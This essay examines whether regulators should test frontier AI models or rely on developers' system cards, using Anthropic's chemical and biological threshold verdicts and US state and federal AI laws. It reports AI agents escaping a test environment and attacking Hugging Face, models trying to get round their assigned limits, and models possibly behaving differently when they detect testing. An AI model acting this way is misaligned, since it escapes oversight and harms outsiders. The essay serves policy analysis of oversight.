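# When regulators should test frontier AI models themselves and when they can rely on developers' results

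## The choice a regulator faces

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Before releasing one, developers test it for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm and for signs that it might act against its users' or its developer's wishes. They then publish the results. Governments that regulate these companies have to decide whether to accept a developer's findings, test the model themselves, or commission someone else to test it. The decision is difficult because the developer knows far more about the model than anyone else but also has the most to gain from a reassuring result.

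On 22 September 2026 Anthropic, a leading American developer, released a large language model called Claude Opus 5.5 together with its *System Card* (2026). A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests and risk judgements for a model. This one assesses Opus 5.5 against two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic treats the model as past the lower threshold, CB-1, which concerns help with known weapons, but short of the higher one, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. A regulator has to decide whether to believe that the model falls short of CB-2.

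### What stands behind the claim

Anthropic defines a model as reaching CB-2 if it can functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The company has in mind a well-resourced team that would ordinarily need to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists, but could do the whole job with the model instead. Anthropic set this threshold and can change it. An earlier wording referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. Anthropic described the change as a clarification, but the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026) refers to an "updated threshold". If ConductAtlas quotes the old wording correctly, "updated" seems more accurate,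 because replacing a world-leading specialist is on its face harder than assisting a team that already has experts.

To argue that Opus 5.5 is below CB-2, Anthropic compares it with Claude Mythos 5.1, a restricted-access model released three weeks earlier. The company reports that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across its tests and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Much of the evidence for the claim is therefore in another document, the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards.

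The evidence there comes largely from experts' judgement. In an exercise known as red teaming, experts in virology, biosecurity, and chemical and biological defence tried to plan a catastrophe with the model's help. They then scored its uplift, meaning how much it helped them, from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could offer). The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the chemistry experts rated the model level with a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No expert gave it a 4. Anthropic also reported that the model offered few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, gave dose and yield figures that proved to be guesses, and made errors that only a knowledgeable user would catch.

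One exercise fits the verdict on CB-2 less well. Frontier Design Group, an outside partner, paired five PhD-level biologists with specialists in using language models and gave them 16 hours to devise a way of protecting crops from an engineered disease. Two teams included plant pathologists and three had general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design and Anthropic agreed that generalists with the model had largely overcome the gap in expertise, though the specialists kept a modest edge. Plant pathologists are not among the world's few leading weapons designers, and five teams are a tiny sample, so the result does not contradict the verdict. But that conclusion is a judgment, and someone who worked for the developer made it.

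The remaining results came from automated tests. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On virology questions with images it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.22. Those tests are relevant to CB-1, which Anthropic already treats the model as having passed. For CB-2, the company used two tasks developed with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology firm. In one, the model has to predict and design RNA sequences, and Dyno has given the same challenge to 57 skilled people for comparison.

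In June, Anthropic placed an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. The experts' findings on Mythos 5.1 were close to those on Mythos 5, and Opus 5.5 came out close to Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5, it has probably misjudged the other two as well, so the successive verdicts don't give a regulator independent reassurance.

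### What outsiders checked

Before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested it for 10 business days under an unpaid agreement. METR ran five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and its tests did not cover weapons.

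Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also names Frontier Design among the pre-release testers. The group may well have run another biology exercise. If so, outsiders did contribute evidence on CB-2, but that falls short of checking the developer's verdict.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on the web forum LessWrong, agrees with Anthropic that, on the public evidence, Mythos 5.1 is unlikely to cross CB-2. It objects, however, that the verdict depends on the subjective scores of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons. It also found no sign that Anthropic had asked a third party to assess the chemical and biological evidence or to verify the claim. A second outside commentary, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, also judges the model's gains probably too small to trigger CB-2. Both give some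 support to the conclusion Anthropic drew from its evidence, but they do not verify the evidence itself, because they start from results that Anthropic selected and published.

### What developers test and publish

The CB-2 tests measure what a model could do for a determined user. A refusal is little evidence of whether the model could have carried out the request, so testers often use a "helpful-only" version, trained without the usual refusals. Anthropic's red teamers generally used an earlier helpful-only version, which still occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and when testers do it badly, the model looks safer than it is.

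Developers also test safeguards, the measures that are supposed to stop a capable model from giving dangerous help. Anthropic screens conversations with classifiers, programs that detect and block prohibited content, and has testers attack them with jailbreaks, prompts written to get round them. It reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Opus 5.5. But safeguards only protect people while they are switched on. Anthropic disclosed in August that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and it downgraded a verdict it had given in February (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). No test of the model would have revealed this, because the problem was in how the company was running it.

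Tests of tendencies measure what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm, such as whether it lies or steps outside the limits set for it. Anthropic runs its models through thousands of simulated scenarios for this purpose. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that, in one evaluation, Opus 5.5 tried to get round its assigned limits about 85% less often than two of its predecessors. Such figures are open to doubt because a model may be able to tell that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and may behave differently as a result. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

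A system card gathers all this into one document. The card for Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas: catastrophic-risk thresholds, cyber abilities, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), the model's welfare, and general capabilities. Anthropic says in the card that it ran most of the evaluations in-house. It publishes a card with each release and, separately, a periodic risk report covering all its models. The August 2026 risk report is current to 15 July, so a regulator looking at Opus 5.5 has its card and a risk report that predates the model.

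### Re-reading, repeating and redesigning

A regulator who doubts a report can do several quite different things about it, and "checking" is a loose word for all of them.

Re-reading means checking whether the developer's conclusion follows from its evidence, which requires no access to the model. The LessWrong reviewers used only published material, but they recommend that for major releases a third party should see all the non-public data behind a verdict and be able to question the developer, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio did for one of Anthropic's risk reports. A re-reader can catch weak inferences and small samples but will usually miss a wrongly recorded score.

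Repeating means running the developer's test again. In the RNA task, for example, Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to two hours of tool use and one million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the reviewers estimate that the human participants had between two and ten times the resources, and they suspect that the model could have done better with more. Rerunning the task with higher limits could settle the point, which the reviewers could not do by reading.

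A regulator that repeats a developer's test reproduces any flaws in it. One of Anthropic's automated evaluations tests whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade the screening done by gene-synthesis companies. Anthropic intends to drop the test and doubts that its scores indicate whether the designs would work biologically, so a regulator could repeat the test perfectly and learn very little about weapons.

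The regulator's last option is to design a new test, with its own question and its own experts. For CB-2, that might mean a larger panel of specialists chosen without Anthropic's involvement. A new test can find a danger that the developer never thought to look for. But it takes the most work, and it may be flawed in ways that are hard to notice without earlier results for comparison. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's reviews of developers' risk assessments and its own evaluations of models under separate headings.

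For a regulator, an independent evaluation is a test that it runs or commissions and whose design, conduct and conclusions the developer does not control. Re-reading the developer's results does not qualify because it involves no test. METR's work on Opus 5.5 comes closer, but no regulator commissioned it and Anthropic had input into the text. How much an evaluator can find depends on its access level, which ranges from sending the model queries to inspecting its weights (the numbers that training produces) and training records.

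### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can err by accepting a wrong report, which allows a dangerous model to be released with safeguards meant for a less dangerous one, or by acting on a false alarm, which delays or restricts a model that was safe enough. False alarms also burden legitimate users. Biologists whose legitimate research triggers the safeguards on Opus 5.5 must already apply to Anthropic for an exemption, and tighter restrictions would presumably affect more of them.

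Three probabilities govern how often these errors occur. The report error rate, π, is the probability that a reassuring developer report is wrong in a way that matters for the regulator's decision. Errors that don't matter for the decision are excluded. For example, Anthropic ships Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1, and if those would also suffice for a model slightly over the CB-2 line, a slight misjudgement of the line would not count towards π. It is also not always obvious what counts as wrong. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low. By September, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from this source as low, because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. One could call the July report mistaken or merely overconfident, and an estimate of π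 would depend on the choice.

The other two probabilities describe the independent evaluation. Its sensitivity, s, is the probability that it detects a danger that the developer's report missed or hid. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that it flags a model that is safe enough. As an invented example, suppose π is 5%, s is 60% and f is 10%. Out of 100 reassuring reports, 5 are wrong. A regulator that tested all 100 models would catch 3 of the 5 dangerous ones, miss the other 2, and raise false alarms over 9 or 10 of the 95 safe ones. Only 3 of its dozen or so alarms would be real. Nobody has good estimates of any of these quantities for frontier models.

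### Who could test, and five answers

Few public bodies are equipped to run such tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute is one. Anthropic reports that the institute tested Opus 5 on simulated computer networks and helped assess the model's alignment. The institute works by agreement with developers and cannot forbid a release. The US government's centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), also tests models by agreement and is not a regulator in the ordinary sense. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator. It supervises compliance with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so.

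A regulator with such powers, or with the means to borrow a tester, has five broad policies to choose from. It can rely on developers' reports, which would mean taking Anthropic's word on CB-2. It can have a government body test every frontier model, including Opus 5.5. It can use private evaluators, non-government organisations such as METR that test models or check developers' claims. It can test only where the result could change its decision, which requires estimating a test's value of information (how much the test would improve the decision, before subtracting its cost). Or it can audit reports unpredictably, with an audit probability p (the chance that it will independently check any given report) high enough to give developers reason to report honestly.

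## The case for relying on developers' reports

California and New York have both passed laws that rely mainly on developers' reports. Supporters of this approach accept that developers benefit from reassuring results. But they argue that developers are still best able to test frontier models, so regulators should ensure that the reports are complete and impose heavy penalties for lying in them.

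### Why the developer might be the best tester

A model's developers know what went into it, where earlier versions failed and how to get its best performance. Outside evaluators start without this knowledge and seldom have much time to gain it. METR, for example, had 10 business days with Opus 5.5. A hurried evaluator could underestimate what a model can do and so give false reassurance. Developers also have the computing power that large evaluations need, and they employ many of the people who know how to run them.

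A developer can also test a model earlier, partway through training, and add safeguards or stop if a dangerous ability appears sooner than expected. An outside evaluator who receives the finished model shortly before release would discover the ability only then. In July 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A government test just before release would have come too late to prevent this. But the agents escaped during OpenAI's own testing, so the incident also counts against relying on developers.

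Relying on developers' reports also limits how many organisations hold sensitive material. A thorough outside test may require the model's weights, a helpful-only version or detailed findings about weapons. Every organisation that holds such material is another target for thieves, and developers fear that their training methods will reach competitors. A regulator can learn the conclusion from a report without holding the material, but then it can't check the conclusion against that material.

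The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took a milder position in its 2025 report on third-party assessments. It held that developers should keep the main responsibility for testing, with outside assessments as a supplement when outsiders have expertise the company lacks or a second opinion would be useful. The Forum represents companies that a regulator would test, so its preference is unsurprising, but that doesn't make its practical points wrong.

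Academics with less at stake have made a related case. Because developers hold most of the safety-critical information about their systems, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Noam Kolt, Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they report it to government, other companies and independent experts, with different details going to different recipients. A government office could then learn of a hazardous finding that would be unsafe to publish. Policymakers could use the reports to write better-targeted rules, and other developers could use them to manage the same risks. This argument supports giving regulators more information, and it is compatible with wanting them to run tests too.

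The policy report behind California's law also supports relying on developers' reports only in part. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models, in 2024 and then convened a group of experts to devise a framework. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It drew on the history of tobacco and fossil fuels, industries in which companies understood the harm their products did well before the public learned of it. If AI developers already know about the risks of their products, the remedy is to obtain that knowledge, and the group recommended public disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. But it called its approach "trust but verify" and also recommended third-party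 assessment, because it held that developers alone could not fully understand the risks of such a new technology.

### What California and New York require

California's legislature mostly adopted the disclosure half in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's counterpart is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law.

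The two laws cover the same companies, apart from a few extra qualifiers in New York's, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer, which has heavier duties, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

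Each large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, assesses catastrophic risk, applies safeguards and protects its model weights. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

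The state does not set the thresholds, so Anthropic can define CB-2 as it likes, provided it publishes any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Whether its rewording of CB-2 was a clarification or an update therefore has some legal significance.

When large developers release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and say how much third-party evaluators were involved. They can do this in a system card. Their frameworks must also describe their approach to using third parties, but neither law requires them to use any. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. They must also send the state regular, confidential summaries of the risks from using models inside the company.

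The laws differ mainly in how reports reach the state and what happens when they don't.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after establishing it, or having reason to believe it happened |
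| Summaries of internal-use risks | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another schedule the office agrees to |
| Whistleblower protection | For employees who handle the risk of critical incidents | None in the Act |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
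| Registration | None | A disclosure statement every two years, and a share of the office's costs |

In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of its four categories require actual harm: death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or injury after a loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. No deaths or injuries have been reported from the attack on Hugging Face, so only the fourth category seems likely to apply, and lawyers could dispute whether it does. A developer might therefore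 have had no duty under the law to report one of the year's most serious AI incidents. Legislators narrowed the definition late in the bill's passage by limiting certain categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

### Making lies expensive

Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption seems fair, but it limits what the prohibition can achieve. If Anthropic's experts honestly misjudged whether Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2, Anthropic has probably broken no law, and the model is just as dangerous as if Anthropic had lied. The threat of punishment can reduce the part of the report error rate, π, that comes from dishonesty or carelessness, but it does much less to reduce honest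 error.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of a developer that counts as "large". California's legislators cut the maximum from $10 million late in the process, and New York's amendment reduced its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. However, a developer could commit several violations at once, and how much a fine deters also depends on the chance of being caught.

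Employees can raise that chance. SB 53 forbids developers from silencing or punishing a covered employee who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger or breach exists. In court, once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, and share these reports with officers and directors each quarter.

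This may be the most useful part of the law for a regulator that does no testing, because an insider can reveal that a developer published one result and withheld a worse one. But it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across a withheld result while doing other work might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law still applies. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill. The red teamers who test whether a model can help with weapons are often outsiders, so some of the people best able to contradict a system card have no protection under SB 53. New York's final act omits both whistleblower protection and the third-party audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

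### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The suit shows how a state can enforce honesty without testing models itself. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight while it was breaking its own internal policies. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. No court has ruled on these allegations.

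OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California's suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If the state wins, the court orders could matter far more to OpenAI than the fines. Older and broader laws may therefore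 penalize false assurances more heavily than SB 53 does.

The state says that OpenAI, by its own account, learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. This is the most troubling detail for a regulator that relies on reports, because a reporting duty can't produce information that the developer doesn't have.

The investigation produced mixed results. The state says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure comes from the company's own reports and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks, but it suggests that official questioning can bring out more than voluntary publication does. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused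 to give details of every incident it knew about. If so, a regulator with legal powers still struggled to get a full account four months after the attack.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of a safety regulator relying on a manufacturer and being badly misled. Two of the airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover.

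The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can use it, but it lets approved employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking on its behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries. For the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated most of this work to Boeing, eventually including the safety assessment that covered the MCAS flight-control software.

Boeing first designed its MCAS software for rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the aircraft's tail surface about four times as far. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that some FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. The safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. But Boeing withheld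 the result of a 2012 simulator session in which one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic.

In *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the plane's two fatal crashes on faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. A year earlier, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, had concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate.

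The FAA failed even though it employed engineers who understood aircraft, applied detailed federal standards and could refuse to certify the design. California and New York lack these advantages. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the state offices cannot block a release, and the reports they receive are about thresholds that the developers set themselves. In a close parallel to the MCAS change, both laws require a new report when a developer substantially modifies a model but leave the developer to describe how it decides which modifications are substantial.

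The prospect of heavy losses did not prevent the deception either. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, including a penalty of $243.6 million, and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Grounding the fleet cost it far more. These sums are far larger than any penalty in SB 53. The employees who kept quiet may never have considered such losses, or thought a crash too unlikely to matter.

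### What aviation kept and what it changed

Defenders of delegation reply that the United States examined this failure at length and still lets manufacturers do most certification work. One reason is cost. In March 2019 Dan Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told a Senate subcommittee that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator is sufficiently engaged.

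Congress therefore changed the rules for FAA delegation. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including information about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must individually approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. Before delegating the approval of certain critical features, it must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond, which were wrong in the analysis of MCAS.

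In 2019 the FAA also took back the work of inspecting each new 737 MAX and issuing the certificate that allows it to fly. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks.

This reply seems right about delegation in general, but it does little to support relying on reports alone. Aviation still uses delegation, but the regulator has a right to the underlying information, sees the riskiest assumptions first and can take work back. SB 53 and the RAISE Act provide little of this. New York's office can add reporting requirements by rule, so it could ask for more of the evidence behind a conclusion such as Anthropic's on CB-2, but it would still need people who could judge that evidence.

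## The case for government testing of every frontier model

New York's office would need people who can judge a developer's evidence. Supporters of government testing want government to employ many more such people and have them test every frontier model before release. They argue that some harms are too large to leave to a company's judgement, and that some of the knowledge testers need is too secret for anyone outside government to hold.

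### Large harms and secret knowledge

If someone used a model to start an epidemic, most of the victims would never have used the model or bought anything from its developer. The developer would suffer too, but it can't lose more than it owns, so fines and lawsuits can't make it pay for all the damage from a catastrophe. Even an honest developer therefore has reason to spend less on testing than the public would want. Economists call harms to outsiders externalities, and they are a standard reason for governments to intervene.

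That shows only that someone other than the developer should check, and a private tester might be enough. The case for government testing in particular rests on secrecy. To judge whether a model's advice about a pathogen would work, a tester may need to know how past weapons programmes succeeded or failed, and governments classify much of that knowledge. A private expert without a security clearance might dismiss an answer that a weapons scientist would recognise as an advance, which lowers the test's sensitivity, s. The expert might also raise the false-alarm rate, f, by flagging an answer that the scientist would know to be a dead end. Tests can also create new secrets, because a record of a model successfully planning an attack could serve as instructions for one.

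Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, has become a leading advocate of this view in Congress. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, he said in November 2026 that outside organisations can help developers assess their models but lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. In June, he said that responsible companies had worked quickly with the government to protect vulnerable organisations after Anthropic announced its first Mythos model, but that the country could not trust that this would always be the norm.

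Ten House members from both parties have since told their leaders that self-reporting and internal evaluations are not enough, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*. But the bills it names mostly concern transparency and risk management, so the members' objection does not show that they want the government to do the testing.

Secrecy is a strong argument for government testing of weapons and cyberattack risks, but a much weaker one for other risks. For example, testers don't need a security clearance to find out whether a model lies to its users.

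### What nine regulated industries suggest

Governments have faced this choice in other dangerous industries. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines who does the auditing in nine of them, using "audit" broadly enough to include testing a model. Eight of the cases are American, and the ninth is the European auditing of large online platforms.

They found that public bodies do more of the auditing when a failure could badly harm outsiders, the risks are poorly understood, checking a company's claims is expensive, and the information involved is sensitive. They call this combination criticality. Public bodies also do more when a few companies dominate the market, because there is less to audit.

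To reach this result, they rated each industry low, medium or high on the four conditions and on three other factors: market concentration, public attention and the scarcity of the necessary skills. They used measurable proxies for each factor. For uncertainty about risk, they used the length of the relevant international standards and the share of them still in draft. For sensitivity, they used the government's own secrecy classifications, and for the burden of checking, they used how invasive the test procedure is. They then compared the ratings with how far public bodies design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it.

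The table gives the average rating across all factors, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and the number of staff that American public bodies devote to auditing. The last column adjusts staff numbers to the size of the US AI industry, using the paper's estimate of $25 billion in 2024.

| Industry | Average rating | Public staff | Staff, scaled to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
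| Aviation | 2.43 | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices and software | 2.29 | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 | – | – |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 | – | – |
| Financial securities | 1.50 | 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
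| Advanced AI | 1.70–2.86 | – | Hundreds |

The range of ratings for AI spans most of the table. At the low end, AI would sit between financial securities and power grids, where private auditors do much of the checking, and at the high end it would rank above nuclear plants. The ratings therefore can't determine how involved the state should be. That depends on how dangerous one already thinks the models are, and the tests are meant to measure that danger.

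More basically, the study describes who audits but does not measure whether public audits catch more problems than private ones, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. They assume that an auditing system works well when the auditor's strengths suit the industry's conditions. But governments may have taken on the auditing of nuclear plants and aircraft for historical or political reasons, and nine cases rated on a three-point scale can't rule that out.

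Stein and colleagues rate public bodies as heavily involved at every stage in aviation, yet the FAA let Boeing do most of the checking on the 737 MAX. A government can therefore receive this rating even when the manufacturer produces nearly all the evidence.

Their recommendation is also narrower than testing everything. Public bodies, or experts they appoint, should run evaluations that concern critical risks such as national security, need access to a model's inner workings and expose sensitive information. Private auditors under public oversight could do most checks of management and security, and run standard question sets that need only ordinary access to the model. A regulator that followed this advice on CB-2 would probably run its own expert red teaming and leave much of the routine scoring to others.

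Even this would take hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States, many of them technical specialists. Investigating a single threat could take up to a dozen people. The authors call their figures rough and concede that an industry's revenue may not reflect how much auditing it needs. The last column supports their caution, since the same adjustment gives anywhere from fewer than 30 people to 2,000, depending on the industry used for comparison. The estimate of a dozen people per threat is probably more useful, because it is based on the work required.

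### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. It would require government testing of "covered foundation models", which New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes as the most powerful AI models. The Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations in coordination with the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence from communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

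The NSA would test covered models for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Before first releasing a covered model, and again before deploying a substantially modified version, a developer would have to give the agency access to the model and to information about its training, the developer's own safety tests and its deployment plans. The NSA could then compare its findings with the developer's.

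The agency would have 30 days to review the model, with one possible 30-day extension. In general, the developer could deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. But MeriTalk reports that the developer could deploy anyway if the government did not finish the review on time.

That last rule protects companies from an agency that stalls, and it gives the NSA a reason to hurry. Its weakness is that if the agency had too few testers to finish, the model would be cleared for release just as if it had passed. Aviation has the opposite default, since an aircraft may not fly until its design is certified.

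The releases of September 2026 show how quickly a shortage of testers could arise. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and, three weeks later, Opus 5.5. Between those releases, on 3 September, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, as AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). If all three had counted as covered models and entered review 30 days before release, the three reviews would have overlapped for about nine days. With a dozen people on each of the bill's four threats, the NSA would have needed 144 testers at once. It could have used the extensions to spread out the work, but that would have delayed a release. The reviews most likely to run past the deadline would be those of the models that take longest to test, which may also be the most dangerous.

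The bill also leaves out some dangers, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Its list of threats covers only what people could do with a model. Gottheimer and Lawler address loss of control in a separate proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop national standards for controlling AI agents, according to CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*. Such standards could matter more than a test before release, which would have come too late for the Hugging Face attack.

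Supporters of compulsory testing disagree about who should do it. An earlier Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than a set amount of computation, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Energy Department oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has powerful computers and scientists with security clearances. The NSA knows more about cyberattacks, but biology is further from its usual work, so it would presumably have to borrow or hire biologists.

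Gottheimer and Lawler's bill is now before two House committees and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and their incoming leaders seem keen to act on AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what those leaders will do.

### The June order and its classified tests

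The United States already has a voluntary version of this scheme. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to design a framework for testing how well frontier models can carry out cyberattacks. Stanciuc (2026) reported in August, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, that the White House had completed the framework by its deadline.

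Participating developers give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before they share it with "trusted partners", a group meant to include companies that run critical infrastructure. The order rules out using the framework to require a licence or permission for new models, so a developer can decline to take part, or take part and release the model whatever the agencies find. The order is also narrower than the bill because its tests cover cyber abilities but not chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

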